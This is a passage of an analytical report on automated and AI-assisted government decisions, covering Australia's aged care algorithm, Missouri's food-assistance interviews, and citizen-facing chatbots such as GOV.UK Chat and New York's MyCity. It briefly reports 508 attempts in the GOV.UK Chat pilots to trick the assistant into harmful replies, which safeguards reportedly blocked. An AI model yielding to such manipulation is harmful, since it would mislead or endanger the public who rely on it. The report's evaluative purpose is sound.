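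Limited aged care funding is another reason. If assessors moved 1,000 people from level 3 to level 4, it would cost $7.7 million a year, enough to fund about 720 level 1 budgets. An assessor doesn't see the people waiting behind the widow. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), reports that in October 2025, before the tool took over, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days.

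The department also cites legal advice that the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each level, so an assessor who chose a different level would be acting outside the law. This does not explain why the government wrote the Rules that way.

### Reported errors and attempts to correct them

HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says the tool underestimates the needs of people with motor neurone disease.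 The disease can progress quickly, so an assessment of what someone can do today may badly understate what they will need in a few months.

Providers earn more from larger budgets and opposition parties gain when the government is embarrassed, so their examples cannot show how common the errors are. Requests for an official review rose nearly six-fold in a year, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by The Nationals Victoria, an opposition party. The rise suggests that many more people dispute their results, but it does not show how often the results are wrong, partly because some people with a wrong result may never ask for a review.

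Open Forum points out that no study has tested how well the tool's combined result predicts the services people turn out to need. It also argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors build up when the tool combines them. This second criticism is less serious, because an assessor uses only the tests a client needs and a small error may not change the level.

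The department has partly blamed assessors for wrong results, arguing that the algorithm relies on their input, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports. In June 2026 it let assessors reopen a finished assessment and amend the answers, which experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called a workaround. Assessors can use the change to correct a mistaken answer, but they cannot honestly use it to fix a wrong level when every answer is already correct.

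An assessor in that position may be tempted to exaggerate the widow's difficulties until the level rises. Boston's housing staff similarly worked around a strict rule by telling favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. False answers would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the algorithm. An open override with a written reason would at least leave a record that the department could check.

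### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the main finding, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman criticised how the department treats errors, but did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one.

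It called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had said in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because the department could follow the calculation but outsiders could not. The published Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was still unclear whether experts could use this information to reproduce a result.

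The department and the Ombudsman also disagreed about testing. The department pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to The Nationals Victoria, officials had already confirmed to senators that the current algorithm had no live trial before it began to determine people's care.

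The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. On 2 July, the Senate had passed a bill to restore overrides, which the governing Labor Party opposed. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would devise its own solution. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

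According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a Senate committee called for immediate legislation on overrides in its interim report in November, and found that the scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and care homes too early. If so, some of the money saved on home care will lead to larger costs elsewhere.

### What an override is worth

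Even staff who may override a system usually cannot do so as often as they like, because places run out and managers question those who do it too often. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides to use over time. By default, a scarce place goes to the neediest household, but the caseworker can give it to another household that would benefit more.

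The caseworker should override only if the gain today is at least as large as the expected value of keeping that override for later. If V is the most benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining cases, the condition is:

gain now ≥ V(cases left, overrides left) − V(cases left, overrides left − 1)

For an invented example, take an assessor with two clients to see and one override. For each client, there is a 50 percent chance that the formula is right and an override would achieve nothing. There is a 25 percent chance that an override would let the client live at home for two months longer, and a 25 percent chance that it would add ten months. The average gain per client is:

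(0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 3 months

An override saved for the second client is therefore worth three months, so the assessor should use it for the first client if it would gain that client ten months, but not if it would gain only two.

| What the assessor may do | Expected gain over both clients |
|---|---|
| Never override | 0 months |
| Override the first error found | 4.5 months |
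| Save the override unless the first gain exceeds 3 months | 4.75 months |
| Override every error | 6 months |

In this example, a single well-used override brings 79 percent of the benefit of unlimited overrides. A government worried about cost could therefore allow a few overrides and still prevent much of the harm, provided that assessors can recognise the serious cases, as the model assumes.

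Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the size of the gains does not affect how often a caseworker should override, as long as their pattern stays the same. If both gains in the example were ten times larger, the threshold would rise from 3 months to 30, and the assessor would still override for the first client a quarter of the time. But if correcting any error gained the client exactly six months, the assessor would override at the first error, or half the time, even though the average gain would still be three months. A department therefore cannot infer from a low override rate that its formula does little harm, because staff may be saving their overrides for the worst cases.

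The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They reconstructed the usual assignment rule from the data and looked for overrides, meaning placements that departed from it. Caseworkers overrode the rule in favour of a type of housing more often when people had recently left it, and less often when it was congested. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern, and none of these patterns shows whether households placed through an override did better.

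### Who would get the exceptions

The St. Louis records also support the case against overrides. Two households with the same needs may get different treatment because one arrived when a place was free. In aged care, the widow's chance of an exception might depend on having a generous assessor, or a daughter who is a nurse and knows which symptoms to stress. A woman with the same needs who dislikes complaining would keep the lower budget. Overrides could then move money towards people who plead well, and nobody would notice those who lost out.

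One weakness of the Senate's bill is that it would let assessors correct results that they think underrate a person's needs or priority, but apparently not results that overrate them. Every correction would cost money, and errors that give people too much support or priority would remain.

People who argue their case well still have an advantage when staff cannot override the assessment. A daughter who is a nurse can influence her mother's answers during the interview and help her request a review, which must be done in writing within 28 days. Someone living alone with a failing memory may miss that deadline. Letting assessors correct obvious mistakes during the visit would help the people least able to complain.

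The department could test whether overrides would be fair by sending a second assessor to a random sample of clients without revealing the first assessor's view. If the two usually agreed on which results were wrong, overrides would mostly correct errors. If they often disagreed, overrides would bring back the inconsistency that the algorithm was meant to end. If assessors often agreed that results were wrong for people with a particular condition, the department would also know which part of the algorithm to repair so that those people no longer needed overrides.

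### Disability budgets and jobseekers' payments

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled Australians, is moving to a similar system. Staff will assess a person's support needs, and computer-guided tools will then generate a budget. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports fears of "robo-planning". Critics also say that a review of a disputed budget can only order a new assessment. That would help someone whose assessor had recorded the wrong answers, but if the formula gives too little for a particular condition, another assessment, however accurate, will produce the same low budget.

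A different failure occurred with jobseekers' payments, which software cancelled automatically when people repeatedly missed requirements such as appointments. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that an official had to consider whether cancellation was justified, but the agencies did not change the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that they had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people over about two years.

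Parliament had given officials discretion in the jobseekers' cases, but the software did not allow for it, so a requirement to follow the law would have protected them. In aged care, the Rules removed the discretion. An older person with a wrong result, such as the widow, cannot make the same legal argument and needs a change in the law.

### A bill to cover every agency

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, the independent MP who had criticised the "culture of compliance" behind Robodebt, introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions across the national government. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and give people the right to a fast review.

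The bill would also create the legal framework and the monitoring body that the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended. The bill grew out of a policy paper that Chaney summarises in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026). The policy paper proposes that agencies assess the risks before they deploy a system, test its decisions and tell people how they used it. Many agencies do not yet meet even the bill's first aim. Information Age's *Govt agencies fall short on automation transparency* reports a check of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, which found that only 13 mentioned the practice in the information they must publish.

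In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent and leave officials more time for complex cases. But she objects that the government's aged care fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in one programme. The effect of her own bill would depend largely on which decisions count as high-risk and how much time officials have to examine them. Delegates with hundreds of files to approve might simply accept the results, even with a right to override them.

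The government accepted the Royal Commission's two recommendations and consulted on a general law. The Ombudsman responded in January 2025 with a submission, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Anderson, 2025). The government had still not legislated when Chaney introduced the bill, and in October the Ombudsman found that the aged care tool complied with neither recommendation. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot pass without government support. It had not become law by early December 2026.

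## Food assistance in American states: overloaded offices and AI beside the caseworker

Many people who applied for food assistance in Missouri could not reach an official for the interview the state required. The state's phone lines could not handle the calls, and its software rejected anyone who had not completed the interview within 30 days. Unlike Australia's aged care assessors, who meet every client but cannot change the result, Missouri's officials had the power to decide. American states now also face large penalties for paying people the wrong amount, and some are turning to AI to help their caseworkers. So far, the evidence that these offices need help is much stronger than the evidence that AI provides it.

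### Missouri's compulsory interview

SNAP, the food assistance programme that Indiana had tried to run through call centres, requires states to interview every applicant. Missouri had federal permission not to schedule these interviews, and instead told applicants to ring a call centre. Most also received one automated call, which could put them on hold.

In *Holmes v. Knodell*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled in May 2024 that this arrangement violated federal food assistance law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. In July 2023, callers waited more than 50 minutes on average to speak to someone. The phone system also rejected 64,053 calls to the interview line that month. When the queue was full, it disconnected new callers if their expected wait plus two hours extended past closing time. The lines were open until 6 p.m., but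 in the first half of 2023 the system routinely began rejecting calls by 2 p.m.

The alternatives often led back to the same queue. Callers could book a phone appointment only after they had got into the queue. The whole state had 15 of these appointments an hour, which it also used for other business. Someone who answered the automated call at work and pressed 2 for "no time now" never received another automated call.

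Denise Davis applied three times. When she called, she sometimes found more than 700 people ahead of her, waited two or three hours until fewer than 100 remained, and then heard a recording telling her to call back later. The website's chat service twice sent her back to the call centre. Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer, paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff told her they were not doing interviews. The state did not dispute that both women were eligible, but it denied their applications because they had not been interviewed.

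Missouri refused almost 60,000 applications for this reason in 2023. The court held that it was arbitrary to refuse everyone on the thirtieth day regardless of how hard they had tried to get an interview. Indiana's letters had not told people what they had done wrong, whereas Missouri's were clear enough but asked for something applicants could not do. When the plaintiffs' lawyers told the state about three dozen or so other people in this position, it promptly interviewed them, so having a lawyer could let an applicant skip the queue.

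A year later, in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), the same court found no progress. The average wait on the interview line was still almost 50 minutes. The judge ordered the state to ensure that 90 percent of callers waited no more than 20 minutes. He also barred it from refusing people who had made reasonable attempts to complete an interview, such as ringing the line more than once and being turned away. The state's call records can therefore protect applicants who could not get through.

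The judge also limited refusals for a missed interview to 20 percent of all applications. He put the rate in March 2025 at 48 percent of applications, but the 2024 ruling sometimes gives a similar figure as a share of refusals. If Missouri refused half of all applicants, 48 percent of refusals would be only 24 percent of applications, which is already close to the limit.

### How a busy line produces refusals

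A small shortage of staff can cause a very long queue. In an invented example, a call centre has ten officials who can each complete ten interviews a day, and 120 new applicants ring every day. Of the callers who do not get through, four in five try again the next day and one in five gives up.

| | Callers | Interviewed | Not interviewed | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
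| Day 5 | 167 | 100 | 67 | 13 |
| Day 10 | 189 | 100 | 89 | 18 |
| Eventually | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The line ends up with twice as many callers as it can serve, although new applicants exceed its capacity by only a fifth. Each day 20 people give up, and the state later denies their applications because they missed the interview. Calling back more often would not help applicants as a group. If nine in ten callers who couldn't get through tried again, 300 people would call each day and 20 would still give up.

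Call centre managers often plan staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up will not ring back, although people who need food usually do. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, built a model in which callers who hang up may return hours or days later, and in which successful applicants return for recertification. They fitted the model to records from four Missouri call centres.

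At one centre with about 52 staff, only an estimated 623 of some 2,930 daily calls came from new applicants. To bring the average wait below one minute, the centre would need 194 staff according to the paper's model but only 125 according to the standard formula. A manager who relied on the formula could hire more than 70 people and still have a long queue.

The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to answer most calls within two minutes. Daw and colleagues calculate that it could cut waits to under two minutes without hiring anyone if officials spent 75 percent less time on each call. With 50 more staff, halving the time per call would be enough. Longer gaps between recertifications would reduce the number of calls. The records counted calls rather than individual callers, so the researchers had to assume how many people ring back and when. Their comparison of the options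 is therefore more reliable than the exact staffing figures.

AI could shorten interviews, for example by checking documents beforehand or drafting the official's notes. But officials can also use the interview to explain a confusing rule or ask about an expense that would raise the benefit. If a shorter interview leaves a question unanswered, the applicant has to call again, which lengthens the queue.

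Missouri's idea of letting people ring when it suited them can improve access if someone answers the phone. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which flexible, on-demand interviews raised approvals by 6 percent.

### Deadlines and merit staff

Missouri could not simply pay a commercial call centre to conduct the interviews. Federal rules generally allow only merit staff to interview SNAP applicants or approve their claims. Merit staff are public employees whom a state hires and promotes for ability and protects from party pressure. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces the requirement to the 1930s, when payments from new state-run benefits arrived weeks late and President Roosevelt blamed incompetent political appointees. Congress extended it to food stamps in 1977.

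States must also decide ordinary SNAP claims within 30 days and the most urgent ones within seven. In 2023, twenty states met the 30-day limit less than 80 percent of the time. Alaska met it 39 percent of the time. Its officials said they had 142 people processing applications but needed nearly 200 to clear the backlog.

New staff need time before they can help. Officials who decide unemployment claims typically train for six to eight weeks but take much longer to master the rules. One Californian official still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. When California hired more staff early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times longer, because experienced officials had to train the newcomers.

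A state without enough merit staff can miss its deadlines or give more work to software, but federal guidance is unclear about how much of it software may do. For unemployment insurance, the Department of Labor reserved four tasks for merit staff in a 2021 letter: advising people on their eligibility, analysing the facts to reach a decision, making the decision, and directly supervising the people who do this work. Yet in its 2012 handbook, the department had accepted automated decisions where the facts allowed only one conclusion. For SNAP, federal officials have said that software may organise the information in a case but that an official must make the final decision.

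The 2021 letter also banned automated findings of fraud. Ho and colleagues link the ban to failures such as Michigan's, where a system accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. A later analysis found that 93 percent of the system's fraud findings were wrong, and most cases had received no human review.

These rules are hard to apply to an AI assistant. A web page that lists the income limits gives general information, but an assistant that tells the cleaner whether her own wages are too high comes close to giving the advice that the Department of Labor reserved for merit staff. The SNAP rule specifies who makes the final decision, but not how carefully that person must read the file. An official's review may therefore protect claimants very little, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed.

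### Penalties for payment errors

Until now, the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost if its payment error rate is 6 percent or higher. Its share starts at 5 percent of benefits and rises with the error rate (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). Missouri could owe $150 million (McNutt, 2026, *Missouri potentially subject to $150 million in SNAP error penalties*). A farm bill that a Senate committee has approved would delay the charges.

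The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. It covers only households that receive SNAP, so it leaves out people like Denise Davis, whom the state wrongly refused. A separate federal measure tracks refusals that were wrong or broke procedural rules. Ho and colleagues report that these rose from 34 percent of refusals in 2019 to 45 percent in 2023, but states face no penalty for persistently high rates.

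A state can therefore lower its payment error rate by losing the households whose benefits are hardest to calculate. Suppose it pays 1,000 eligible households an average of $200 a month. Wages vary in 200 of them, as the cleaner's do, and the state miscalculates each of their payments by $80. Extra paperwork then causes half of those 200 to drop out.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 1,000 | 900 |
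| Total benefits | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Payment errors | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| Payment error rate | 8% | 4.4% |

The state avoids the penalty without calculating anyone's benefit more accurately, and 100 eligible households lose their food assistance.

Since 1 October 2026, Missouri has reviewed documents on applicants' housing costs, childcare expenses and assets, according to KCUR's *Missourians now have more paperwork to qualify for SNAP benefits* (2026). The following month, Cunningham reported in *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP* (2026) that applications were rising while approvals fell. Advocates suspect that the added paperwork is keeping eligible people out. The documents may also have exposed some ineligible applicants, and the state could help settle the question by publishing how many refusals were for missing papers. Fannin found that error rates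 fell when recipients had to report less, so adding paperwork is not the only way to reduce errors.

### AI that checks a claim before payment

States can also reduce errors by having an experienced official check a caseworker's calculation before any money goes out. They do not have enough staff to check every claim in full, so many already use statistical risk scores to choose which to examine. Chohlas-Wood compared this approach with a proposed AI system that would read the whole file and flag specific problems, such as a wage that does not match the payslip.

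He simulated both methods, and a combination of the two, on federal records from 2024. In these records, 26 states and the District of Columbia had error rates of at least 6 percent.

| | Risk score | AI flags | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | A claim likely to contain an error | A specific possible error | Flags first, then other risky claims |
| Assumed time | 10 minutes for each part of a claim | 5 minutes per flag | As for each method |
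| Assumed chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% | As for each method |
| Places brought below 6%, out of 27 | 25 | 19 | 26 |

Risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as risk scores combined with AI flags, in cases where both methods reached the target. AI flags alone were less effective in states such as Massachusetts, because a system that reads the file cannot find a job that the applicant never mentioned.

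Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI system would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in the file and that 80 percent of its flags would be correct. The simulation does not test whether a system can do this. On those assumptions, a reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour corrects 12 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 7.7 errors. A reviewer working from risk scores checks six parts of a claim an hour and would correct only three errors even if every part contained one. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the assumptions, although the combined method stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

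During the pandemic, California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a fraud detection system had flagged, and about 600,000 of them proved legitimate. Finding fraud is a different task from spotting a mistyped wage, but the case shows why a state should test its flags before relying on them. Where it can, the state should also keep paying people while an official checks the flag. Otherwise, a false flag could lead to a request for more documents and then to a procedural denial.

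A flag would show the reviewer the two figures that disagree, unlike the Dutch risk score, which came without reasons. It could also help claimants, for example by showing that a caseworker had ignored the rent a claimant reported and paid them too little. A state could use the same system to check refusals before sending the letters, but the new penalties give it no financial reason to do so.

### Testing state chatbots

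States have often introduced AI without measuring how well it works. Ho and colleagues found chatbots for unemployment insurance in 26 states and asked each three questions. They counted an answer as useful if it dealt with the question or linked to a page that did.

| Question | Useful answers, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 |
| What documents do I need? | 8 |
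| Am I eligible if I quit my job due to health issues? | 6 |

Georgia had said that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 percent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. When asked the same question, New Jersey's chatbot replied that pandemic benefits had ended, which could make people think they could no longer claim any benefits.

Five states' chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and these did much better on the three questions. The researchers then gave them a harder test of 11 questions. Indiana's chatbot answered ten correctly, Florida's and Mississippi's nine each, Michigan's six and South Dakota's three.

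The type of mistake matters as well as the number. Indiana's chatbot gave the weekly requirement as three attempts to find work, when the state required two, so someone who believed it would make an unnecessary attempt each week. Mississippi's gave the earnings requirement as $780 over a full year, when claimants needed to have earned that much in their best quarter. This could encourage a few people to apply in vain. Overstating the requirement would be worse, because it could stop eligible people from applying, and there would then be no refusal to review.

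The audit dates from July 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. But even the best model can give a wrong answer if the agency's documents are out of date. The test also had few questions and did not put them to officials, so it cannot show whether a claimant would have done better by phone.

### The tax agency's phone line

Ho and colleagues cite the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, as evidence that such a comparison is possible. The IRS has long evaluated its phone help for taxpayers, and it kept doing so as it added machine assistance. At one time, its evaluations included test calls like those mystery shoppers make. Accuracy is easy to score on such calls because the agency can know the right answers in advance. But Daw and colleagues note that the questions are artificial, so the scores may overstate how good the answers are for callers with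 complicated circumstances.

A benefits agency could put the same test questions to its officials, its chatbot, and officials using an AI assistant. It would then know which gives the most accurate answers and on which subjects. The officials' results would matter because human decisions are often poor too. From 2010 to 2019, states met the federal quality standard for unemployment decisions only 52 percent of the time.

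Ho and colleagues argue that the law already requires this kind of evaluation. American courts decide how much protection a claimant is due partly by weighing the risk of a wrong decision and how much another procedure would reduce it, as the Missouri court did. An agency that has never measured its system's errors cannot say how great that risk is. One state agency claimed that its AI had "taught itself" all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month, but clearing a backlog does not show that the decisions were right.

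### When officials follow the assistant

Officials' accuracy when using an AI assistant depends on more than the assistant's accuracy. Daw and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. The chatbot's overall value also depends on what happens when it is wrong.

In an invented example, caseworkers alone answer 70 percent of questions correctly. With a correct suggestion they answer 90 percent correctly, and with a wrong one 40 percent. If the assistant is right with probability *a*, it helps when:

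90a + 40(1 − a) > 70

The assistant therefore has to be right more than 60 percent of the time. Automation bias raises this threshold. If caseworkers trusted the assistant so much that they were right only 10 percent of the time after a wrong suggestion, it would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

The bias is not inevitable. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than advice from a human expert. This does not rule out excessive trust in the algorithm, because people may also trust human experts too much.

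In the second experiment, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, which the researchers call "selective adherence". A caseworker who does this may question a warning about one family and accept the same warning about another, so human review can add unfairness to advice that treats both alike. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants and took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

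A shared assistant might also make officials more consistent. Participants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) said that caseworkers interpreted SNAP policy differently, and they hoped a language model would help standardise the answers. It could, but any wrong interpretation would then spread as widely as a misreading of policy written into software.

### What officials ask AI to do

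Officials already use general chatbots for much more than answering questions about benefits. *GovChat* is a collection of 3,216 conversations that officials in 15 state and local governments in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota had with chatbots from 2023 to 2026. Researchers obtained the conversations through public records requests. About 20 percent concerned policy analysis, 16 percent contracts and 10 percent communication with the public. Officials also used the chatbots for ordinary office work such as drafting emails.

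A wrong answer can do more harm in policy analysis than in a single benefits claim, because it may end up in the manual that every caseworker follows. In the *GovChat* conversations, 19 percent of the chatbots' legal citations were wrong. Officials also asked chatbots for value judgments, which no one can check by looking up a citation.

The Roosevelt Institute warns that AI can create work for officials as well as save it, because they have to check its output and help people whom a chatbot has failed. The calls that reach them may also become harder. Suppose officials take 100 calls a day, half lasting 10 minutes and half lasting 30. If a chatbot handles all the short calls, officials spend 1,500 minutes a day on the phone instead of 2,000, but their average call lasts 30 minutes instead of 20. A manager who judged them by average call length would wrongly conclude that they had become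 slower.

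## GOV.UK Chat and New York's MyCity: AI assistants that answer citizens' questions

A caseworker who uses an AI assistant can catch its mistakes before they reach the claimant, but the British government's GOV.UK Chat and New York City's MyCity chatbot answered the public directly. Journalists found the New York chatbot telling employers they could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal, and a new mayor shut it down in early 2026. In March 2026, after more than two years of testing, Britain opened its assistant to everyone with the government's phone app. The two assistants had surprisingly similar accuracy rates, so it matters what each rate counted.

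### One question about childcare

Suppose the cleaner has a baby and types "What free childcare am I entitled to?", a question suggested in the government press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. *DSIT*, the official technical record from October 2025, and the later *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe what the assistant does with the question. Both are by the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and runs the assistant.

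1. A filter looks for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and bank cards. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells her.
2. A language model sorts the question. It separates greetings, requests for advice and harmful requests from questions that government guidance can answer, and it can ask her to clarify.
3. The system searches about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 pages, which it has cut into passages along their headings. Each passage has a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the search can find relevant text even if she words her question differently.
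4. The model writes an answer from the passages it has received. If they cover only part of her question, it gives a partial answer and directs her to the closest guidance.
5. A language model checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. If the draft fails, she doesn't see it.
6. She gets the answer with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them. It may also point her to the government's childcare calculator.
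7. The system stores the question and answer for 12 months, and staff review them for mistakes and misuse.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike the Social Security Administration's phone bot, which chooses from fixed replies, GOV.UK Chat writes a new answer each time. The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the right page or the model leaves out a condition.

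The cleaner's entitlement depends on her child's age, her earnings and where in the UK she lives. A caseworker would ask for these details or look them up, but the assistant cannot see her records. The Government Digital Service's press release *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) stresses that the assistant does not attempt to give advice. Yet it also suggests asking "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", and "would I get it?" is a request for advice on eligibility. The calculators partly solve the problem because they ask for the relevant facts.

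### From 1,000 testers to every app user

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first public trial, and the service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two larger pilots. The web pilot began with business users, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*.

| Stage | Language model | Users | Questions |
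|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, late 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 invited | – |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | GPT-4o at the start | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, four weeks in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 641 | 2,670 |
| All app users, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | Claude | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 |

GDS switched the assistant on for all app users in March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. In the seven weeks before the official launch, people asked it about 300 questions a day, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users at the launch. Only about 1.4 percent of them had tried the assistant.

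The government hopes the assistant will reduce the number of calls to its phone lines. The tax authority alone handles about 100,000 calls a day, according to Computer Weekly, so 300 questions would have made almost no difference. The press release cites research suggesting that the assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions. But some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, which the assistant cannot yet arrange.

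Only people with a smartphone, the app and a government login can use GOV.UK Chat, although everyone can still read the guidance on the website. Computer Weekly also mentions known problems for people who rely on assistive technology. GDS planned to start testing ways to offer the assistant on the website later in 2026, and is experimenting with AI that acts for users as well as answers their questions.

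During the two pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving a harmful or inappropriate reply. GDS says its safeguards stopped all of them, but the AI Security Institute, a government body that helped test the system, warned that nobody can guarantee they will stop every future attempt. The safeguards also slow the assistant down. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were happier in tests with faster replies. GDS could show the first words while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign safeguards that now check the whole answer before anyone sees it.

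### What 90 percent accuracy means

GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76 percent at its earliest benchmark to 90 percent. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed were correct on part of the question. The developers assess accuracy and completeness separately, but the published rate combines them, so it doesn't show how many of the failed answers were false.

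The assistant answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy rate applies only to questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer, 9 get a false or incomplete one, and 12 get none.

In the app pilot, 73 percent of users surveyed found the assistant useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These figures seem to be based on 45 responses, or about 33 and 29 people. In the 2023 trial, which had 157 responses, the figures were nearly 70 percent and just under 65 percent. The samples are too small to show whether opinion changed. User ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who has to ask about a rule usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

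An outside test in May 2026 found lower accuracy on tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group describes three of the answers in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026):

- Someone with £5,000 in bank interest asked whether they needed to file a tax return. The assistant gave the correct £10,000 threshold and explained that other factors could matter.
- Asked whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, the assistant said no. In fact the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.
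- Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The assistant said no, although the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income. It went on to suggest checking the threshold.

Relying on the second answer could be expensive. If the house had gained £100,000 in value and no relief applied, the giver could owe tax on that gain without having received any money. LITRG's test suggests that an average across all topics may be too optimistic for tax. It does not disprove the 90 percent figure, because LITRG used far fewer questions than GDS and gives no overall score. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the assistant does not draw on the tax authority's manuals.

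### Warnings under a trusted name

GDS tells users that the assistant can make mistakes, but in the 2023 trial some users underestimated or dismissed the risk because they trusted GOV.UK, whose website was more accurate than the assistant.

The designers responded by making the chatbot look different from the website, giving it an avatar, an emoji and the label "experimental" so that people would see it as a new product (Government Digital Service, 2024). The app version looks more official. According to *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026), the designers removed the avatar to save space and wanted the assistant to fit recognisably within the GOV.UK brand. They kept the "experimental" label and added three introductory screens, one of which warns of mistakes and asks people to check the sources. Users said the assistant seemed more capable than they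 had expected from a government chatbot, which could again lead them to trust it too much.

People in the pilots expected warnings and liked having links to the sources. But they may not open them, and someone who reads every linked page loses much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. LITRG worries that people will read only the first line of an answer, which in the winter fuel example was a confident "No". GDS could learn more by recording how often people open a source after an answer that later proves wrong.

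### MyCity and the employers' tips

New York launched its chatbot in autumn 2023 under Mayor Eric Adams to help business owners understand city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

In March 2024 the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY reported that the MyCity chatbot gave business owners false answers about the law. It said that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords did not have to accept tenants who received rental assistance. Quartz points out that New York has banned such discrimination since 2008, with some exceptions. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

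If a business owner followed these answers, someone else could lose money or a home. A worker whose employer kept her tips on the chatbot's advice, for example, would not have seen its warning or been able to check its sources.

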